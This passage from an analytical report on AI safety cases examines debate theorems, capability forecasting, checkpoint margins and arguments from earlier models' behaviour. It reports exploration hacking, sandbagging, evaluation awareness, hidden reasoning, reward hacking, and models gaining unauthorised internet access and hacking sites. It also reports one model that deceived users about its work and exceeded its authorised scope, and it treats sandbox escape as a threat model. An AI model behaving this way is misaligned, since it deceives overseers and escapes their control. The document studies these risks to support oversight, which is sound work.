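The argument also depends heavily on exploration. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the actions a model tries. If a debater never tries a winning counterargument, perhaps because it is deliberately avoiding it, its scores can level off far below what the best strategy would earn. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, and they call the lack of one a major gap. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that the worry is realistic. They built models that resisted some reinforcement learning by limiting their exploration.

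The premises of the safety case differ widely in how well anyone can support them.

| Premise | Support | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Good strategies exist that do not need impossible amounts of computing | A proof for the chosen debate rules | Theorem |
| The debaters have stopped improving | Training records and sample outputs | Empirical |
| They have stopped at the best strategies | Weak theoretical evidence, no exploration guarantee | Hope |
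| Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | A proof for the chosen rules | Theorem |
| Examining every argument would give true answers | Theory, plus trials that compare human judges with known answers | Partly empirical |
| Small changes in the evidence rarely change the answer | Nothing yet | Hope |
| Continued training keeps errors rare | Checks that the developer has set it up properly | Empirical |
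| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Expert analysis of possible attacks | Judgement |

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also wrote it for the use of a trained model, and it is weaker for the training run that produces one. Early in debate training, the debaters are far from equilibrium, so the developer cannot rely on a small ε. The developer must assume that any number of actions could be bad, so the argument depends entirely on containing the model within the datacentre.

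The sketch partly addresses the objection by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished. This is because the sketch's central evidence is a theory of how training shapes the model, which developers can work on before a run.

### How much the theorems guarantee

The theorems must handle arguments that both debaters know are wrong but neither can refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is infeasible. A dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. One of these claims must be false, but neither debater can tell which, so an opponent who has to pick the false one will probably lose.

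In prover-estimator debate, one model (the prover) breaks a claim into subclaims, and another (the estimator) gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover breaks that subclaim down in the same way, the error falls to about 1 point, so the prover earns little reward for hiding a false subclaim among true ones.

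An honest prover needs an argument that a few wrong subclaims are unlikely to overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a stability number ρ (unrelated to Christiano's ρ). If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most p, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × p. For example, suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

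By their theorem, the prover at equilibrium answers more than 1 − 5e of questions correctly, where e is an accuracy that the developer chooses. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim, and the argument must be stable. Each condition can fail on at most e/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where d is the depth of the breakdown, and training must come within the same distance of equilibrium. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and e = 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600. For the 0.1% error rate in the sabotage example, the limit is one in 1.28 million. Nobody has shown that real research questions come close to meeting these limits.

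Unstable arguments mostly make the method less useful, because an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average, although individual answers can be wrong. An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. The current version corrects this.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the averaging. Its second debater can object that an argument is too delicate, or pick a subclaim at random, using carefully chosen probabilities. Suppose the first debater falsely claims that two-thirds of 99 papers support a conclusion, when a majority do not. At least a quarter of the papers it cites must be misdescribed, so a random pick has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one. With three layers of such claims, the chance is at least 1 in 64, and about 300 independent debates would expose the lie with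 99% probability. Examining every branch would take 970,299 checks. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that a judge can check a computation of about a million steps by reading only 23 bits, but they assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions the usual assumption that the two debaters are equally able and one is truthful. It offers proofs that need only one model, for example when a few wrong answers from the judge would not change the result.

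The weak premise in the safety case is that training will find the winning strategies, and none of these results shows that it will. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies that question directly and finds problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. It also finds that, for some problems, a model that would learn after m mistakes with a perfect judge must make a number of mistakes proportional to m × k if the judge is wrong k times. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time may therefore train a model that is wrong much more often, and the sabotage calculation needs the model's error rate.

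### Worst-case reasoning in research

Christiano also uses worst-case reasoning to decide which training methods are worth developing. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between proposing a method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces a model that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the method, even if he doubts it would happen.

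Christiano gives the example of training a model on human ratings of predicted video. The model might understand the world better than the raters do, gain influence in ways they cannot see, and tamper with the cameras so that the future looks wonderful. He thinks this is likely eventually but far from certain, and his argument requires only that nothing he knows rules it out.

Working from worst-case assumptions is faster because inventing one failure takes less work than predicting how a real network will behave. A method that withstands the invented failures also might work on future models that nobody can yet describe. Filling in the details of a failure story can also show that it is impossible. Christiano withdrew a story in which a model fully simulated the physics of its surroundings, because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it, though he thought a more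 realistic version was still possible.

One objection is that this standard rejects methods that would work, because it rules out a method that fails in one plausible world out of a hundred just as it rules out one that fails in ninety-nine. Christiano reports that many people think his task is impossible, and that others find his imagined networks unrealistic. He replies that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. He puts the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, though he admits that this rests largely on intuition.

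The objection is stronger for a company planning a training run than for a researcher. A researcher who rejects a workable method loses some time but can return to it. A company that rejects every method with a plausible failure story currently has no method left to train with, and if it trains anyway, it needs to know how likely each failure is. Christiano does not expect a literal proof of safety. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments and several years in which people look for a plausible failure and don't find one. He also wants experiments to proceed in parallel, because there may be no great theoretical insight to find.

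## Can a model's capabilities be bounded before it is trained?

Several of the worst-case arguments ultimately depended on a claim about capability, for example that the model could not find a dangerous output. An inability argument depends entirely on such a claim. It has three premises.

1. Anyone who causes the harm must be able to do certain tasks.
2. The planned model will not manage those tasks.
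3. If it could manage them, tests would reveal it.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises. Developers need the third because they never observe a capability directly and have only test scores. The second premise is only a forecast until there is a checkpoint to test.

### From a feared attack to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how to write an inability argument about cyberattacks. They designed the template for release decisions, but much of it also applies to training runs.

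They start with risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, an AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as skillfully as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They say the developer should examine at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a harder one.

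The developer then chooses proxy tasks to stand in for the attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a specially prepared system to find a hidden string of characters. To interpret the scores, the developer must measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The developer can then claim in the safety case that a non-expert with the model still does worse than an apprentice without it.

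Suppose, using invented numbers, that apprentices solve 30% of such exercises and non-experts with the model solve 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. The model passes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the true success rate with the model were also 30%, a score of 7 or lower would still occur by chance about one time in 18.

Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case. These are the main ones that concern the tasks and tests.

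| Defeater | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly | Have outsiders review the choice of tasks |
| Skills may combine in ways that separate scores do not show | Have outsiders review the choice of tasks |
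| Others may know better ways to draw out the model's abilities | Set the capability limit low |
| An attacker may have better training examples than the evaluators | Set the capability limit low |
| The model may deliberately do badly | Train it further on demonstrations of the tasks |

The reasoning about easy risk models also has a weakness, which is that it relies on people's judgment of which attacks are easy, and a model may not find the same ones easy. A model might fail a beginner's exercise and succeed at something that experts find hard.

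A training run also needs a different list of tasks. Goemans and colleagues mostly ask how much a model helps a human attacker, whereas the developer in the three-month example worried that the model would break out of its sandbox by itself. Goemans and colleagues deal with entirely new kinds of attack by watching for them after release and withdrawing the model if necessary, but during a training run the developer would have to rely on containment and monitoring.

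### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws, the best-tested forecasting tool, predict a model's average error, or loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe the standard formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Developers train many small models, fit A, B, E, α and β to the results, and calculate the loss for the model they plan to build.

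For example, suppose E is 1.6, the other two terms are 0.2 each, and both exponents are 0.3. The loss is then 2.0. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as much computing and halves each of the two terms, so the loss falls to 1.8. Another hundredfold increase in computing brings it to 1.7.

A forecast like this would bound a model's capabilities if each ability appeared at a known loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives some support for a link, reporting that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data. Developers can therefore make an inability argument when a planned model will be trained on the same data as a model they have already tested and will reach a loss no lower than that model's. In that case, they can expect similar abilities from pretraining.

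However, a company that wants a more capable model usually plans to reach a lower loss than any existing model has. The correspondence between loss and abilities doesn't show which abilities will appear at that loss, and *Small-Scale Experiments* acknowledges that these can be hard to know in advance.

### Forecasting particular abilities

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth improvement in performance as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with larger models, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

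Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend for a given task can depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one group's models but improved steadily in another's, although both groups had used some of the same training data. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data seemed better. They add that these are failures of current practice, which better methods might overcome.

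Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got much better results by predicting test scores directly from the amount of computing used in training. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the smaller runs for each of twelve popular tests. They used these curves to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first, then the scores from the loss, was less accurate because the errors of the two steps compounded.

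*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar average error, 1.99 points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Its method trains a separate network to predict a model's later scores from the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Because the method needs scores from early checkpoints, it is more useful during a run than before one.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues controlled every detail of their own models and chose widely used tests, while Lourie and colleagues compared a broader set of tasks from other people's experiments. A developer forecasting its own next model is closer to the first situation, and an error of 2 points is small enough for most planning.

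An average error is not enough to support an inability argument, because the error for the dangerous ability could be much larger. When fitting their curves, Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. Their method therefore predicts how an ability grows after it has become measurable, and it cannot predict an ability that no smaller model shows.

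Their formula shows how much a developer could miss even if it holds perfectly. If Q is the share of tasks a model solves and C is the amount of computing, then

−log Q = A/Cᵅ

Suppose a small model solves one task in a thousand, and α is 0.3. On a test with 200 tasks, it would probably solve none. With a hundred times as much compute, −log Q falls from 6.9 to 1.7, and the model solves about 18% of the tasks. The success rate rises smoothly with compute, but a developer who looked only at the test results would see the ability appear suddenly.

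A forecast based on pretraining also leaves out what happens afterwards. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training often draws out hidden abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computing can differ greatly. A reinforcement-learning run is a form of later training, so its developer has to predict effects that the forecast doesn't cover.

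### A safety margin at each checkpoint

Since forecasts are this uncertain, a developer can limit how much training each one covers. The developer tests a checkpoint, estimates how much more capable the model could become before the next test, and continues only if that estimate is below a limit.

The test also has to allow for imperfect elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, tools or further training. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeating these until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more effort brings little improvement. How much effort is needed depends on the attacker. A modest effort may be enough if the worry is a non-expert, but a government's hackers would try everything. Reinforcement learning is itself a powerful method of elicitation, so evaluators have to draw out as much capability as the rest of the run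 might.

In an invented example, a developer believes that breaking out of its sandbox would take a skilled person at least 8 hours, and sets that as the limit. The current checkpoint can do tasks that take a person 2 hours. The developer expects that time to grow by a factor of 1.5 before the next test, and thinks that better elicitation could reveal three times as much ability.

2 hours × 1.5 × 3 = 9 hours

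The run must stop, even though the measured ability is only a quarter of the limit. With the same two factors, the run could continue only if the measured ability were at most 8/(1.5 × 3) hours, or about 1 hour and 47 minutes.

The developer could test more often, so that growth between tests is no more than a factor of 1.33 and the product stays within 8 hours. But the interval has to run from when the developer saves one checkpoint to when it acts on the results from the next. If it saves a checkpoint every two weeks and testing takes a week, the model can improve for three weeks in that interval.

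It could also work harder on elicitation, but that might not lower the estimate. Suppose the evaluators get the same checkpoint to do 2.5-hour tasks and can now argue that further elicitation would add at most another factor of 1.5. The estimate falls to about 5.6 hours, and the run can continue. If they instead reach 4 hours, the estimate is still 9. The measurement is more accurate in both cases, but only the first result shows that the original allowance was too cautious.

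A limit on task length also needs a success rate, because a model will sometimes complete tasks much longer than those it completes half the time. If a model completes an 8-hour task in 5% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Krajewski and colleagues also forecast the effect of repeated attempts on programming tests, with an average error of 2.8 points.

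### How well can the margin be measured?

METR measures ability in the same way as this example. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 1.5 in about 52 days and by a factor of 1.33 in about 37. But this trend compares finished models, and a single training run may not follow it.

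The method works only while the tests are hard enough. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and did not consider the resulting figures robust.

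A figure of "at least 16 hours" can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't support an inability argument, which needs an upper limit. The developer also can't use it to calculate growth, because that requires two reliable measurements. Even if the reading were exactly 16 hours, the allowances in the invented example would raise the estimate to 72 hours. The developer would then need a limit above 72 hours and a good reason to believe that the harm takes that long.

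Scores can also rise very quickly between tests. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments in which a model has to work out what to do, was designed to be easy for people, who can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score among leading models was 0.50% when it released the test in March 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. A developer that had set a limit of 50% in March would have had a hundredfold margin, and a new model would have exceeded it within six months. (The two scores come from models built by different companies, so they show how fast the best available models improved, not the growth within one run.)

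On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. Better elicitation alone cut its failure rate from 37.3% to 0.1%, with no change to its weights. Evaluators who had only the standard harness would have missed this improvement.

### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should be built within limits so that it empowers people and people stay in control. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass an agreed level of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports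 that the limits could change as safeguards and human capabilities improve. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity and partly by other evaluations.

Jakub Pachocki had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where the company published its own models' scores for the first time. On OpenAI's main test data, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, a model's average uncertainty about the next token has fallen from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.2. A model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

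Pachocki argues that perplexity will stay informative as other tests become too easy. Developers can also forecast it before a training run and measure it easily during the run. But he says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects major new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

One of his caveats is that laboratories use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the first appears better. Dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes would remove this difference.

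Companies can compare their models directly when they cooperate. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. But the data come from OpenAI's internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the published values.

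Pachocki's caveat that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning is more serious for safety. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over much of that period, METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. A bound based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

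The last difficulty is that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of a model's avoidable error if the unavoidable part of the loss is 0.60, but less than a quarter if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects smaller and smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum, so equal reductions in perplexity would not be equally safe.

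Perplexity therefore can't serve the purpose that energy served in the 1946 calculation. Developers can measure and limit it, but they don't know the value at which a given harm becomes possible, and models can gain abilities in other ways. It is more useful as a signal to stop and test. A developer could pause pretraining whenever the loss falls below that of any model it has examined, and continue only after thoroughly eliciting the model's capabilities.

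Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be, and according to InfoCom, OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits. The proposal does specify that a developer must show it can reliably monitor the model's behaviour to pass the first limit, which is a control argument rather than an inability argument.

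## Is the good behaviour of earlier models evidence about the next one?

A developer that cannot show its next model will lack dangerous abilities may still argue that the model will probably not misuse them. Before the training run, the developer has no checkpoint to observe, so the evidence has to come from earlier models. This argument from similarity has four premises.

1. The developer's earlier models behaved acceptably.
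2. If they had behaved badly, someone would have noticed.
3. The next training run differs only slightly from the earlier ones.
4. Small differences in training produce small differences in behaviour.

If all four premises are true, the next model will probably behave acceptably too. A developer can check the third against its own records, but it has no theory from which to derive the fourth, the continuity premise.

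### What continuity requires

The premise can take the form of an inequality:

increase in misbehaviour ≤ L × change in training

L is the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 task in 10,000. If each doubling of reinforcement learning adds at most another 1 in 10,000, a successor trained with four times as much will misbehave in at most 3 tasks in 10,000. If each doubling can add 1 in 100, the successor could misbehave in about 2 tasks in 100, despite the earlier model's good record.

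Nobody knows how much behaviour can change from one model to the next. A developer can measure how much it changed between past models, but the largest change so far may not be the largest possible. The argument therefore makes good behaviour probable but, unlike the physicists' calculation for nitrogen, doesn't set a limit on how bad the outcome could be.

Small increases in misbehaviour also compound. If misbehaviour becomes 50% more common with each new model, it is about 58 times as common after ten steps, although no model looks much worse than the one before.

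### How similar is similar enough?

Anthropic uses the argument in its risk reports, starting with a pilot in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a limit set in advance.

Anthropic (2025) examines whether its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions of its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Part of the evidence comes from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers and staff had used it very widely, and researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous goals in it without finding a viable attempt at sabotage. Anthropic judged that Opus 4 differed only moderately from Sonnet 3.7, so experience with Sonnet 3.7 was meaningful evidence about Opus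 4.

Outsiders cannot check that judgement because Anthropic redacted its estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4. METR saw the estimate and, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed that the risk was low and that Anthropic had good reason to withhold the figure. METR also said that this information about the differences between models was the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment.

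Anthropic said publicly when the comparison would stop working. A later model would need a fresh examination if it had at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task) as the last model the report covered, if its pretraining brought gains worth five times as much computing, or if its reasoning was ahead of Opus 4's by at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. The reasoning condition covers growth that happens in smaller steps. If each new model had four times as many episodes as the one before, every step would stay within the fivefold limit, but the total would reach 64 times the original number after three steps. The models' reasoning would probably have moved too far from Opus 4's long before then.

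Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. By the time Anthropic published the argument, it no longer covered the company's newest models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies the same reasoning to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also argues more broadly that any model it trains in the near future with its current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across many situations. A developer could make this broader claim before a run, whereas the rest of the case depends on tests of the finished model. Anthropic warns that this form of argument cannot show that all future models are safe. It applies only when a model has a predecessor that was trained similarly, is not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs under close observation. Even then, someone could change a model's behaviour by poisoning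 its training data, without any change in the company's methods.

Two months later, Anthropic had to apply the argument to Claude Mythos Preview, which was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore gave the comparison with earlier models less weight. METR's published assessments did not supply the missing evidence, because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the February report and METR's review of it apply only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

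Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-behaved model it had released, yet rated its risk as higher than that of any earlier model. Both can be true because risk depends on how often a model attempts harm and how often it succeeds. For example, if a new model attempted sabotage once in 200,000 tasks instead of once in 100,000, but 10% of its attempts succeeded instead of 1%, successful sabotage would be five times as common. A new model can therefore behave as well as earlier ones and still pose more risk.

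### Would anyone have noticed?

Good behaviour by earlier models is stronger evidence of safety the more likely it is that a dangerous model would have been detected. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its methods produce models with dangerous goals, and an 80% chance of detecting such a model. If nobody sees anything wrong, the chance of dangerous goals falls to about 2%. If the chance of detection is only 20%, the chance of dangerous goals falls only to about 8%.

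Anthropic argues that if an earlier model had behaved well only during tests, it would have seen signs of this, because the model should sometimes have acted differently when it was confident that testing was over. Its earlier models behaved in much the same way in internal tests, in use by staff and in use by customers. For example, Sonnet 3.7 tended to write programs that merely produced the answers a test expected, and Anthropic saw this both before and after release.

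METR was less sure that misbehaviour would be visible. Anthropic had claimed in 2025 that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might do simple reasoning about a bad goal, or about whether it was being tested, without writing any of it down. METR still thought this was unlikely to be a serious problem, partly because of experience with previous models, so its reassurance also relied on the new model being similar to earlier ones. It also complained that Anthropic had not made clear how much its conclusion depended on the comparison with earlier models and how much on tests.

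Anthropic's report of August 2026 is more explicit about this dependence. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company acknowledges many of its claims would fail if its models were very good at acting covertly, and that it rates the risk "low" rather than "very low" because its uncertainty has grown. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble. He points out that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company found out only through a later review. That failure makes a figure like 80% in the calculation above hard to defend, though it doesn't show that the models had dangerous goals.

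Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement-learning run. A roughly tenfold rise within a single run is evidence against continuity. Evaluation awareness also makes clean test results less informative.

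If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, evaluators will underestimate how often it misbehaves, and the size of the error depends on which tests it recognises. For example, a model might misbehave in 5% of situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests at random, evaluators will measure a rate of 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 4.0%, which is still a small error, but if it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Recognition is probably not random, though. Scenarios that give a model an obvious chance to do something terrible may be the easiest to recognise, so the error could be largest where the developer most needs an accurate result.

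Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 reasoned about being tested roughly as often as Opus 4.5 did. That reasoning moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to cooperate with harmful requests. Anthropic did not think this had caused it to miss important problems, because it had improved its tests, studied the model's internal workings and observed the model in real pilot use.

### Does behaviour change smoothly?

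GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a model that behaved worse than its predecessor. In September 2026, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the new model. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within its authorised scope, going ahead without asking permission and sometimes reaching for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

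Jain gives no figures, so we cannot estimate L from these remarks. They do show that a developer that has recently trained a model, employs a large safety staff and has strong reasons to want a releasable product can still get a new model that behaves worse than the last one. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests that it blames the later training rather than the pretraining.

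Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 was more mixed. The company greatly scaled up reinforcement learning but saw no significant increase in reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in how a task is scored. The exception was work through a computer's graphical interface, where the model was moderately more overeager. Opus 4.6 was also much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so, and more willing to deceive others when told to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly. L may therefore be small for one kind of misbehaviour and large for another.

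Anthropic has also deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model whose misalignment was subtle or consistent. In one study, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, and it readily confessed until they trained it intensively not to. These results support the continuity premise because they suggest that a small accident in training is unlikely to create a model that schemes skilfully. But the experiments mostly used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's much greater ability significantly limited its confidence that such findings applied to that model.

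OpenAI has found that training a model to behave well in one area can improve its behaviour in others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to the usual reinforcement learning. These conversations called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered areas including deception, flattery, reward hacking and health advice. Training on health conversations alone improved the results on deception and reward hacking, and training without any health or science data still improved the results on health.

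If each evaluation were an independent coin toss, the chance of 44 or more improvements would be less than one in a million. The evaluations surely overlap, but luck is still a poor explanation. However, the count doesn't show how large the improvements were, and results on 9 evaluations did not improve. The study also compared models trained with and without the extra data, not a model with its more capable successor. It cannot rule out that the model behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

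The new model's good traits lasted, which is the most relevant result for continuity. Hostile prompts that badly destabilised the ordinary model had much less effect on the new one, and further training on harmful examples eroded its good traits less. The next training run is also further training, so a model with durable traits is more likely to come through it unchanged. But bad behaviour learned in one area can spread to others, which is why the researchers asked whether good behaviour does the same. If behaviour depends on a few broad traits, it may withstand many small disturbances but change in many areas at once when training teaches the wrong trait.

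### Before and after

Even a perfect record would not satisfy Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill people or resist correction. They argue that developers have to give a model the right goals before that point, and that those goals must remain right after it, in conditions that nobody could test because a failed test would be fatal.

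They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power, but the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away. As the country's dictator, he could order an army to intimidate parliament, and his good conduct in the town reveals little about whether he would.

A developer might instead trick a weaker model into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a model is, by assumption, weak enough to fall for the trick, and that hearing about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. To predict the behaviour of a model with real options from that of the fooled one, the developer needs an untested theory of how minds change as they become more capable. They add that Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions in a thousand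 areas but would still have failed anyone who used it to send a payload at close to the speed of light.

The objection is to the continuity premise. Two training runs may use nearly identical data, methods and computing power, but if only the second model can escape oversight, it may behave very differently from the first. A small improvement in capability can be enough to make escape possible. Developers cannot forecast particular abilities well, so they may not know which run will produce a model that can escape.

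By itself, the argument shows only that the crucial case is untested. Bob might govern well. To conclude that developers should stop, one must also believe that an untested transfer of goals is likely to fail, or that even a modest chance of failure is too high when everyone's life is at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that researchers understand AI far too poorly to get it right the first time.

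### Would smaller failures come first?

The strongest reply is that developers will see informative failures before fatal ones. Anthropic considers the case of a model that decides it cannot risk getting caught and behaves well for many months after release, so that its good record is not evidence of safety. But Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a model at or below the level of early 2026 models would reach that state without intermediate failures that revealed the danger.

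To be patient in this way, a model has to keep a stable goal, see why it should hide that goal, judge its own chances correctly and never slip. A model with only some of these abilities would probably act too early or leave evidence. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic reasoned similarly about models that might fake incompetence. Its models had become more reliable gradually, so Opus 4 could be faking its weakness only if models had quickly gone from being truly unreliable to being reliable and both able and inclined to hide it.

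Gradual steps help because they create more chances to see a warning. Suppose five misaligned models come between the first that might attempt something harmful and the first that could succeed, and each has an independent 60% chance of failing visibly. The chance that none of them does is only 1%, compared with 40% if there is a single model in between. But the models share most of their training, so if one has learned to behave well until it could succeed, the others may have too. In the worst case, good behaviour from all five is no more reassuring than good behaviour from one.

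A warning also has to lead to a real repair. Developers train against the failure and retest the model while it still cannot escape, but good results won't show whether the training removed the bad goal or taught the model to hide it better. If the model is hiding the goal, the problem remains and the developers can no longer see the behaviour that warned them of it.

GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against continuity, but it fits this reply well because OpenAI could see its misbehaviour and act on it before release. What OpenAI learns from the misbehaviour matters more than having caught it. An explanation that predicted which changes in training would bring the deception back would be much more useful than a later model that happened to score better.

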